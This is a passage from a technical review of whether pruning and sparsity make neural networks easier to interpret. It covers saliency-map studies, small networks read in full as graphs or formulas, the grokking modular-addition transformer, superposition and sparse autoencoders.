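Von Rad and Seuffert applied the score to GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024). They removed varying amounts of single weights, whole filters or whole input channels. They found no significant relationship between the share of weights removed and the average score (correlation 0.092). But GoogLeNet was a poor candidate for improvement, because it had the highest average score of the 835 classifiers that Zimmermann and colleagues compared.

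Some pruned networks got high scores without retraining, even though they classified only about 0.1% of images correctly, no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. Zimmermann and colleagues saw something similar in ResNet-50. Its score was above chance before any training, apparently because many units responded to colour. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as accuracy improved. They suspect that training first produces detectors for simple things such as colours, then replaces them with detectors for more complex things that people find harder to recognise. Pruning alone can also produce simple detectors. In *Concept-Monitor* (2023), some units matched concepts such as colours after the network was pruned and reset to its random starting weights, without any retraining.

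The score therefore measures how easily an observer can tell what activates a unit, but it reveals little about how the network reaches its answers. A unit that detects blue is easy to understand even if later layers combine it with other units in a useless way. Pruning could make the network's decisions easier to follow, or ruin them, without changing the score.

Another reason for caution is that von Rad and Seuffert found consistently low scores in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class and so has an obvious purpose. In the three pruned networks they checked, units for classes the network recognised well scored no better than the others.

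### What a heat map leaves out

Other researchers judged pruned networks by their saliency maps, often using a formula called Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculated how much the score for a class would change if each unit in the last convolutional layer responded slightly more strongly. Averaged over all positions in the image, this gives a number αₖ for unit k. If Aₖ is the unit's map of outputs, the heat map is

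max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

The heat map is bright where units that favour the class respond strongly. For the classifier VGG-16, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, which software enlarges to cover the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that such a map can show where a cat is without making clear why the network classified it as a "tiger cat".

Even a perfectly accurate heat map wouldn't show the whole function a network computes. Suppose one unit detects wheels and another detects windscreens, and both output 1 for a photograph of a truck. One network adds the two outputs to get its "truck" score, while another multiplies them. Slightly raising either output has the same effect in both networks, so their heat maps are identical. But if something hides the windscreen, the score falls by half in the network that adds and to zero in the one that multiplies.

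Some maps that look convincing barely depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed variant, stayed almost the same, so they would be useless for finding out what a network had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that such results depend on the images. The technique that Guided Grad-CAM adds to Grad-CAM passed the paper's modified tests.

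### 37,500 answers about heat maps

In the January 2025 version of their paper, Merkle and colleagues asked people to judge Grad-CAM maps from pruned networks. They trained VGG-16 to sort photographs into ten classes, such as dogs, churches and parachutes. They pruned only the convolutional layers, at compression rates from 2, which leaves half of the weights, to 32, which leaves about 3%. Those layers contain about 15 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights, so even the most heavily pruned version kept well over 100 million.

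In a preliminary study, workers on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph between two heat maps, one from the unpruned network and one from a pruned version. They chose the algorithm that seemed more reasonable, or said that both were equally reasonable. Among those who expressed a preference, 53.4% chose the network pruned at compression rate 2 over the unpruned one, and 47.1% chose the network pruned at rate 32. For rate 2, about 39% of all answers were "equally reasonable", so roughly 33% favoured the pruned network and 29% the original.

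The next experiment collected 15,000 answers comparing the unpruned network and those pruned at rates 2, 4 and 8, on a scale from −2 to 2. The largest average preference was 0.027, for rate 8 over no pruning. But when workers compared rates 2 and 8 directly, they very slightly preferred rate 2.

The workers also hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.086. Merkle and colleagues pointed out that answers about the same pair of maps varied less than they would have if workers had picked all five options equally often. But this would also happen if workers avoided the extremes, and alpha takes that into account. These ratings are therefore weak evidence that pruning improved the maps.

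In the last experiment, workers saw only the 10% of the picture that the heat map ranked as most important, and had to name the class:

| Compression rate | Correct | Wrong | Don't know, or none of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unpruned) | 85.8% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 86.4% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 82.1% | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| 8 | 81.2% | 5.4% | 13.4% |
| 32 | 81.3% | 4.5% | 14.2% |

(The paper gives the number of answers as 7,500, but 2,500 tasks with five answers each make 12,500. That figure also fits the total of 37,500 for all three experiments.)

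Workers gave 14 more correct answers out of 2,500 with pruning at rate 2 than with no pruning. Heavier pruning lowered their accuracy by about four or five percentage points, but the effect varied by class. At rate 8, accuracy fell from 88% to 76% for parachutes and rose from 90% to 97% for dogs.

Maps score well on this test if they leave a recognisable object visible, whether or not the network uses the object sensibly. For one photograph of a chainsaw, Merkle and colleagues thought that the unpruned network and those pruned at rates 8 and 32 relied more on the person's pose and a nearby tree. At most one worker in five recognised the class from these maps. If the maps were accurate, they showed something useful about the networks, but the experiment counted them as poor explanations.

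### When the measures disagree

Researchers can also test saliency maps without human raters. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned ResNet-18 on the same ten classes. Accuracy was 84.2% before pruning and 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed. They measured how concentrated each map was on a few pixels. They also replaced pixels with neutral values, starting with those the map ranked highest, and recorded how quickly the network's performance fell. A fast fall suggests that the map's top-ranked pixels mattered to the network.

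Light pruning made the maps more concentrated, most of all when 10% or 20% of weights were removed, depending on the saliency formula. Results on the pixel test were less consistent. Maps based on plain gradients did best at 20% pruning, while maps based on integrated gradients, which combine the gradients for a series of scaled versions of the image, did best at 50–70%, even though Suwal and colleagues thought these maps looked noisier. So the maps that looked best did not always best identify what the network used.

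Suwal and colleagues also looked for concepts by grouping patches of parachute photographs that produced similar activity in the network. With 10–20% of the weights removed, the most important groups still showed canopies and sky. From 30%, the groups increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures and scenes, and at 70% most had little to do with parachutes. Frankle and Bau found no loss of concepts at that level of pruning, but they used a larger network and counted the units that matched named concepts. Suwal and colleagues judged the groups by eye, and only for one class.

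*Smaller is Better* (2025) reports sparser, more comprehensible maps for pruned traffic-sign classifiers, with example pictures as evidence. But a clear picture or a good automatic score may not help anyone understand the network. In the experiments in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021), automatic measures of interpretability didn't reflect what mattered to people.

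### Convolutional networks and transformers

*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effects of pruning depend on the type of network. It compared two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and ResNet50) with two vision transformers (ViT-B/32 and Swin), which cut an image into patches and combine information from different patches. The researchers trained all four networks on ImageNet and pruned them in rounds until almost no weights remained.

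Two scores measure how well each saliency map matches the outline people drew around the object in the photograph. The first is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the outline, so a map with 70% of its brightness there scores 0.7. The second is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that fall inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels in the object.

Removing 15% of the weights from ResNet18, or 25.8% from ResNet50, slightly improved both accuracy and the map scores. Swin improved only partially at 50%, because one of the scores got worse. ViT-B/32 did not improve in this way at any pruning level. These gains are too small, and occur with too many weights still in place, to make a network readable, since ResNet50 would still have about 19 million weights.

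As pruning increased, the convolutional networks' accuracy fell, but their map scores stayed level or rose. A map can therefore keep highlighting the object while the network gets worse at recognising it. In ViT-B/32, the scores for integrated gradients fell along with accuracy, but those for maps of the transformer's attention stayed stable. Some of the convolutional networks' scores came from Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the test by Adebayo and colleagues.

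The maps were still useful for suggesting explanations. The unpruned ResNet50 identified one fish as a sturgeon, and the map highlighted its body. As pruning continued, the answer changed to a chameleon and then a Komodo dragon, while the maps increasingly emphasised the fish's scales and the pattern of a net. Cassano and colleagues inferred that the network had come to rely on textures that resemble reptile skin. Confirming this would require changing the texture without changing the fish's shape and checking whether the answer changed.

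## Small networks read in full: graphs, formulas and algorithms

Saliency maps and names for units leave out most of a network's calculations. If a network is small enough, people can draw all of them. In 2020, Stanislav Böhm and colleagues tried this with a classifier of handwritten digits. It had two hidden layers of 32 units each, 26,432 weights and an accuracy above 95%. They used the lottery ticket method to prune it to 539 weights, or 2%, and accuracy fell to 90.5%.

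### Drawing every calculation

Böhm and colleagues drew the pruned network as a flow graph. Each vertex is an input or an operation, such as a multiplication, an addition or a ReLU, and each edge carries a value from one vertex to the next. The graph of the toy network y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) would have six vertices. The digit classifier's graph had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges, and they found it difficult to learn anything from it.

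Most of the edges ran from the pixels to the first hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has one weight for every pixel, so its weights can be drawn as an image, with positive weights in green and negative ones in red. The unit's sum is high when the ink falls on the green areas and not on the red ones. People can take in hundreds of weights at a glance in such an image, so there is little reason to prune them. Böhm and colleagues therefore left the first layer dense and pruned only the other two.

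The new network kept 95% of the original weights, over 40 times as many as the first version, and its accuracy was 93.5%. It was also easier to read, because the layers that still needed a graph had several times fewer weights than before and the whole calculation for a digit fitted into one clear diagram. But it was harder to tell from some first-layer images what the units detected, which had been clearer for some units in the heavily pruned version.

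The diagrams showed that the score for the digit 2 is always −2.39, whatever the image, so the network answers "2" only when every other digit scores lower. People could also follow a single image through the graph and see, for example, that an image of a 1 gets a low score for 0 mainly because one unit responds to ink in the middle.

Readers of the work then noticed that most of the first-layer units rule digits out. Two of them count ink near the bottom edge as evidence against a 1, although a 1 seems as likely as a 7 to reach the bottom. This happens because whoever prepared the images shifted each digit to put its centre of mass in the middle. A 7 has most of its ink at the top, so centring moves it down and its foot ends up nearer the edge than a 1's. The network recognises a 7 mostly by the empty rows this leaves at the top. Similarly, a 3 has most of its ink on the right, so centring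 moves it left, and ink at the far right suggests a 2.

As with the pneumonia records, more test images from the same collection would not have revealed this. If this explanation is right, the network should also do badly on digits centred in another way, such as by their outlines, but the readers did not test this.

Böhm and colleagues drew two other networks. One balanced a pole on a simulated moving cart, and its pruned version got the maximum score without using the cart's velocity. The other was a convolutional digit classifier with 187 weights left and an accuracy of 80%. The number of weights is a poor guide to how much there is to read, because a convolutional network reuses each weight at every position in the image. The graph for the classifier's "7" score alone had 1,659 vertices.

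Drawing weights as images works only if the inputs form an image. One reader also objected that the dense first layer mainly turns the picture into a short list of numbers, and that a decision tree could do the rest.

### Networks that become equations

Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, aimed to produce a formula, which is shorter than a graph. Their network, the equation learner, takes weighted sums like any other, but its units compute functions common in physics. Some take the sine or cosine of their input, some multiply two inputs, some apply an S-shaped curve and some pass their input on unchanged. If few weights remain after training, a reader can follow the connections and write the network out as a formula.

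Training has three stages:

1. For the first quarter of training there is no penalty. An L1 penalty at this point would push many weights to zero before they had a chance to change sign, and they would tend to stay there.
2. Until 95% of the way through, an L1 penalty removes connections.
3. For the last 5%, the penalty is off again, but weights below 0.001 stay at zero. L1 makes every surviving weight too small, so without this stage the formula would have the right form but the wrong constants.

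Martius and Lampert trained many networks with different settings and chose one that ranked well on both accuracy and the number of hidden units in use.

The equation learner was trained on 1,000 noisy examples from a pendulum, with the angle x₁ and the angular velocity x₂ between −2 and 2. The correct outputs were x₂/9.81 and −sin(x₁). The network learned 0.103x₂ and sin(−x₁), which is almost exactly right, since 1/9.81 is about 0.102 and sin(−x₁) equals −sin(x₁). An ordinary network did nearly as well on new examples from the same range. On examples from a range twice as wide, its typical error was 0.364, compared with 0.016 for the equation learner.

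Simplicity sometimes favoured the wrong formula. One target included x₂ × cos(2πx₁ + π/4), and a correct network would have needed at least six hidden units. The network that Martius and Lampert selected had five. Instead of multiplying, it added waves whose positions shifted with x₂. This can imitate a product because

sin(θ + kx₂) − sin(θ − kx₂) = 2 cos θ × sin(kx₂),

and sin(kx₂) is close to kx₂ when kx₂ is small. The network used shifts of 0.41x₂. With k = 0.41, the imitation in effect replaces an x₂ of 1 with 0.97, an x₂ of 2 with 1.78 and an x₂ of 4 with 2.43. It therefore works well near the training range, which ended at 1, and badly far outside it. Someone who read the formula would also conclude, wrongly, that the system contains no multiplication of x₂ by a cosine.

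In another test, training got stuck on an approximation in nine runs out of ten, even though the correct formula was simpler. When Martius and Lampert removed cosine from the available functions, training found the correct formula every time, but a scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't know to remove it.

The method also fails when the network's units can't express the correct formula. The equations for a pendulum on a moving cart involve division, which the network lacked. The network fitted the training range as well as an ordinary network did and was about as wrong far outside it, so its accuracy on familiar data didn't reveal that its formula was false. *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control* (2018) added division and a more reliable way to choose between formulas, and its network identified the motion of a cart and pendulum from just two short random runs.

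### A curve on every connection

*KAN* (2024) introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection applies a learned curve instead of a weight, and each unit adds up the results. A single layer is therefore an additive model. Inputs interact when the next layer applies a curve to each sum.

Since there are no weights to penalise, the L1 penalty applies to the size of each curve, measured as its average absolute output over the data. The L1 penalty alone didn't make the networks sparse enough, so the researchers added an entropy penalty, which is lower when a few curves account for most of the total size. Two curves of size 0.5 have the same L1 penalty as one of 0.9 and one of 0.1, but the equal pair has an entropy of 0.69 and the unequal pair 0.33. After training, pruning removes every unit whose largest incoming curve or largest outgoing curve is below a threshold.

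Suppose the data come from exp(sin(πx) + y²), and the network starts with five hidden units. After training with the penalties, four of them do almost nothing, and pruning removes them. This leaves three curves:

- from x to the hidden unit, a curve that looks like a sine wave
- from y to the hidden unit, a parabola
- from the hidden unit to the output, an exponential

A person, or a program that suggests matches, replaces each curve with the function it resembles. Training then continues on the few numbers that stretch and shift each function. The result is exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)), and the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, which confirms the formula.

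Other pruned networks take more thought to read. A network trained to multiply x and y kept two hidden units and only straight lines and parabolas. It uses the identity

2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²).

If x is 3 and y is 4, this gives 49 − 25 = 24, and half of that is 12. Each curve is simple, but a reader who doesn't know the identity might not recognise multiplication.

For the relativistic formula for combining velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), the researchers built a five-layer network by hand, but pruning found one with two layers. They later recognised its method as a trick from physics, which converts each velocity to a quantity called rapidity, adds the rapidities and converts the sum back. If u and v are both 0.5, their rapidities are about 0.55 each, and the sum of 1.10 converts back to 0.8, which matches the formula's 1/1.25. Physicists who know about rapidity may find the smaller network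 illuminating, but other readers would probably find the five-layer version easier to follow. *KAN* acknowledges that pruning may compress information more than people are comfortable with.

On a problem from pure mathematics, the automatic formulas were much less readable. The task was to predict a number called the signature of a knot from three geometric measurements, λ, μᵣ and μᵢ. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had earlier found, with help from an ordinary network, that

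λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²)

predicts it correctly 83.1% of the time. The best automatic formula scored 84.0%, but it has over 20 constants and nests sines, tangents and exponentials inside one another. A person could calculate its output but could hardly say what it means. Two shorter formulas scored only 62.6% and 71.9%. When the researchers told the program to look for one polynomial divided by another, it found

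4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²),

which is close to the mathematicians' formula and scored 82.8%. The readable result depended on a person's guess about the form of the answer.

### Formulas that change with the random seed

Several functions can fit the same short stretch of curve almost equally well, so the choice between them may come down to chance. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters on ten equations from physics. The standard method, which matches each curve to a function separately, often gave different formulas after small changes to the training settings. On one equation, its average squared error over three random starting points was about 1,310, with a standard deviation of 2,210.

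Sovrano and colleagues instead put each of 25 candidate functions on a connection in turn, briefly retrained the whole network each time, and kept the function that gave the lowest error. On the equation above, this cut the average error to 0.74. When they varied the network's width, the penalty and the number of pruning rounds, versions of their method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. The largest improvement over the standard method was 99.8%. On the other three equations, separate matching did best, but only when the network started with a different kind of curve.

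These scores measure prediction error, so they don't show how often either method recovered the true equation. The comparison may also put the standard method at a disadvantage, because Sovrano and colleagues switched off its preference for simpler functions. They did so because any simplicity score depends on which functions are in the library and how one writes them.

Others now favour recognisable functions from the start of training. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) penalised the length of the network's description and measured how closely short expressions could match its curves. The matches were generally closer for their networks, which were often far smaller and had competitive accuracy on real data. *Symbolic-KAN* (2026) also builds a choice between symbolic functions into the network. Extra size makes these networks more capable but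 harder to interpret, so *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) instead starts with an oversized network and uses gates to remove connections and choose the number of layers.

### Addition on a circle

Equation learners and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks use parts that people chose for their readability, but in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) read a small transformer, an ordinary type of network that is also behind today's language models. It had a single layer with 512 ReLU units, and its only task was to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

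Exclusive-or is the same task on a clock with two hours, and here too the whole function is an interaction.

The network first looks up each of the 113 numbers in a table that gives 128 values per number, or 14,464 weights in all. Nanda and colleagues found the pattern in this table with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five. A few numbers are enough to describe a wave, but hardly any of its values are zero. The table was therefore simple but not sparse, and someone looking for weights near zero would have missed the pattern.

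The network works roughly like this:

1. For each of the five frequencies k, it turns the number a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. These are the coordinates of a point that has moved k × a/113 of the way around a circle.
2. It does the same for b and combines the two, using cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb) and the matching rule for sines. This adds the two angles.
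3. It scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies, with a weight for each.
4. The answer with the highest score wins.

The frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When the sum is 100 + 50 and c is the correct answer, 37, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. With equal weights, the cosines add up to a score of 5. For the wrong answer 38, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to −1.97. A single frequency would also rank the correct answer first, but it would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. Using several frequencies makes the gap much wider.

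Anyone who can add could predict this network's answers without reading it. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They found that 433 of the 512 units closely followed a short formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

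### How weight decay uncovered the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues trained the network with strong weight decay on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other 70%. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

The explanation let Nanda and colleagues look for the algorithm before the jump. At many points in training, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. This revealed three phases:

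- Up to about 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and didn't use the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, it came to rely on them more and more. The sum of the squared weights fell, but accuracy on new pairs hardly changed.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded, the squared weights fell sharply and the network became accurate on new pairs.

Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than using the circular algorithm, so once both methods got the training pairs right, weight decay favoured the algorithm. With less weight decay, these networks took much longer to switch from memorising to the algorithm, and without any regularisation they didn't switch. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites cases of grokking without weight decay, so weight decay isn't always necessary.

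Later work supports the main outline. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes memorisation followed by two stages in which weight decay removes leftover noise and refines what the network has learned into a few frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a study of two-layer networks, describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the Fourier structure forms.

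Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. The analysis was also easier because waves are a natural way to describe numbers on a circle. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* presents an approach that doesn't require knowing the Fourier structure in advance.

### Solutions that just happen to work

Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that successes like this should be rare. He began with networks in which each unit receives input from at most two others. These could still learn a simple function with a few jumps. He could draw everything that happened inside them, but the drawings didn't help him understand how the networks worked.

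He then replaced the units with a grid of black or white cells. Each cell applies one of two rules to its neighbours in the row above, such as "both are black" or "exactly one is black". To train the grid, he changed the rule of one random cell at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. In one experiment, with a different pair of rules, he trained the grid to produce a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. A grid with a single well-placed cell using the second rule would have been enough, but training usually found a much more complicated solution that, in his words, just "happened to work".

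Making the grid smaller didn't make it easier to understand. Wolfram used an exhaustive method to find the smallest grids that compute a simple function of three yes/no inputs. The function's answer is yes when exactly one of two conditions holds: the first input is yes, or at least one of the other two is. These grids show no obvious structure. A grid he built by hand from the function's formula was considerably larger but easy to follow. The two-layer network for relativistic velocities and the digit classifier that became clearer with more weights raise the same difficulty.

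Wolfram attributes this to computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run every step. He thinks that training draws on such processes because they are common and varied, and that forcing networks to be understandable would probably take away much of their power. On this view, people could trace every step of a trained network and still have no shorter explanation of why it works.

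The modular addition network is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, because ordinary training produced an algorithm that can be described in four steps. One difference is that Wolfram's training accepted any change that didn't make the result worse, so nothing pushed it towards simpler solutions. Weight decay pushed the transformer towards a simpler solution, but by favouring small weights rather than few of them. The resulting waves were simple, but a count of the weights wouldn't show it.

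Wolfram's examples also don't rule out a short explanation of his grids that he couldn't see. The transformer's table of 14,464 weights was hard to interpret until Nanda and colleagues looked for waves in it. Wolfram allows for exceptions, which he calls pockets of computational reducibility, and asks whether they coincide with anything people care about. They do for the pendulum and modular addition, but people knew a short formula for each before they trained the network. Nobody has a comparable formula for recognising a chainsaw in a photograph, so researchers who study image-recognition networks can't be sure that a short explanation exists.

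## Units with several meanings, and what sparsity does to them

Nanda and colleagues could replace most of their transformer's units with short formulas because each of those units followed a single frequency. Units in language models trained on ordinary text are rarely this simple. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one thing monosemantic. Knowing that a polysemantic unit is active tells a reader little about the input. The weights leading out of it are just as hard to interpret, because they apply to everything the unit responds to.

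### More features than units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the best-known explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" for a property of the input that is useful to the network, such as "this text is in Korean". There may be far more features than units, but most features are rare, so a network can store several in the same units and seldom confuse them. They call this superposition.

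To study it, they built small networks and chose the features themselves. The input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with some probability and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network squeezes them into m hidden values, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has one column of weights per feature, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network uses the same weights to store a feature and to read it back. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on important features counting more.

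With five features and two hidden values, the network stored more features when they were rarer. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

### Two features in one hidden value

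The smallest case has two features and one hidden value, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are

x₁′ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

x₂′ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

| x₁ | x₂ | h | x₁′ | x₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the sign of h shows which one it is. If both are present, they partly cancel and both outputs are wrong.

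The alternative is to store x₁ alone and always guess the average of x₂. Suppose the features are equally important and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. Ignoring x₂ then gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing gives p²/3, because it fails only when both features are present. For p = 0.1, the loss is 0.031 when x₂ is ignored and 0.003 with sharing. For p = 1, the losses are 0.083 and 0.333. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

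The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, an x₁ of 0.8 would also produce an x₂′ of −0.8, and a linear network never gains from storing more features than it has hidden values. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so about 31% of a feature's signal leaks into each neighbour. A negative bias can bring the leaked signal below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero.

These hidden values aren't quite units, because they don't pass through a nonlinear function. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, features began to line up with units. In a network with ten features and five units, when features were present at least half the time, every unit represented a single feature. When they were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form exactly ten pairs, and each unit belongs to four of them, so each unit would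 respond to four unrelated features.

Networks can also compute with features that share units. The absolute value of x is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which takes two units, so without sharing, 40 units could compute the absolute values of only 20 features. But networks with 40 units learned to approximate the absolute values of many more, and once the features were rare enough, every unit was highly polysemantic.

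Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, where nobody knows the true features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) shows that even when all features matter equally, a network may drop some entirely while others overlap. Some units may also only seem to mix several concepts, because the inputs that activate them share a word with several senses (*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, 2026).

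### What this predicts for pruning

On this account, an ordinary network roughly imitates a much larger one that has few connections and a separate unit for every feature. People would like to interpret that larger network, but pruning can't produce it, because pruning never adds units.

The two weights in the two-feature example are equal in size. Setting either to zero erases a feature, and pruning cannot give each feature its own hidden value. Pruning could therefore make this hidden value monosemantic only by discarding information.

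A real network may have spare units, and retraining after pruning could move features into them. But the usual training loss rewards accuracy and doesn't specifically reward putting features in separate units. Consistent with this, Frankle and Bau found that the number of units that matched a concept in their image classifier didn't rise as they removed weights.

### Sharing by accident

Units can also become polysemantic when there are more than enough for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace this to the random weights from which training starts, which make each feature affect one unit slightly more than the others. An L1 penalty on the units' outputs then strengthens this lead until the feature affects only that unit. If two features start out affecting the same unit most, but in opposite directions, both continue to affect it, as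 in the example with W = [1, −1].

With n features and m units, this should produce about n²/(4m) shared units. For 256 features, that is 64 shared units in a network of 256 units and about four in a network of 4,096. Experiments followed this pattern. Noise in the units can have a similar effect. But each input to these networks contained only one feature, so sharing never caused an error. If features often appeared together, training would favour separating them.

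In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the same kind of L1 penalty removed superposition, at the cost of a higher loss. It did so by eliminating the less important features. An L1 penalty on outputs can therefore prevent sharing that saves space and still lock in sharing that arose by chance. (The L1 penalties used for pruning apply to weights instead, so neither result carries over to them directly.)

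*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) found that networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units. Each network had 1,024 units and had to recover 512 rare features from 64 random mixtures of them. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one unit to themselves and five had two.

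Monosemantic units tended to have negative biases, which keep a unit off unless its input is strong. So Jermyn and colleagues started every bias near −1, and the networks became highly monosemantic whatever the step size. This worked about as well as the best L1 penalty on outputs, though about 65 units still responded to most of the features. On a harder task, calculating absolute values, negative biases weren't enough on their own.

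Extra units also made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation. To reduce the computation, Jermyn and colleagues gave the layers a fixed, random set of connections, but even modest sparsity raised the loss considerably. Pruning might do better, because it keeps connections selectively.

### An activation function that hid the problem

A few months before the toy models, many of the same researchers had tried to make large language models more monosemantic. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual nonlinear function with

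SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax raises e to the power of each unit's value and divides by the total for the layer. Units with large values therefore suppress the others. The values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature concentrated in one unit keeps its strength and a feature spread over many units loses most of it, which should encourage training to give features their own units.

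On its own, this made the models perform like models 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard spread, restored the performance.

The researchers then rated 60 units from each model without knowing which model each unit came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 units in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

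LayerNorm had also restored some of the superposition. When a feature is spread over many units, SoLU shrinks it, but LayerNorm can scale it up again. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". The unit's weak responses were to unrelated text much more often after LayerNorm than before it. This check was informal, but it suggests that the network still used features that people would miss if they looked only at the units' strongest responses. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their ratings for the same reason.

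### Looking for the features afterwards

If features are overlapping directions across the units, researchers can leave the network alone and search for those directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few learned features:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The first line gives the activity of each feature, using a table of weights Wₑ and two biases, b and c. In the second, dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty on f, and the penalty leaves only a few features active at once. Bricken and colleagues rewrote the activity of 512 units as 4,096 features, most of which were much easier to interpret than the units.

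More recent tests cast doubt on these features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mixed 3,200 known features into 100 numbers and trained four kinds of autoencoder to find them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of the four kinds recovered only 7–9% of the features. On real language models, autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns were kept at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses.

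### Features before and after pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, used sparse autoencoders to compare language models before and after pruning. They took three models with one to two billion parameters and removed up to 60% of the weights, choosing which to remove either by size alone or with Wanda, which also considers how active each weight's input is. They did not retrain the pruned models.

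For each version, they trained autoencoders on activations from a middle layer, allowing 64 active features at a time. A feature survived if its direction and one in the pruned model's autoencoder were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

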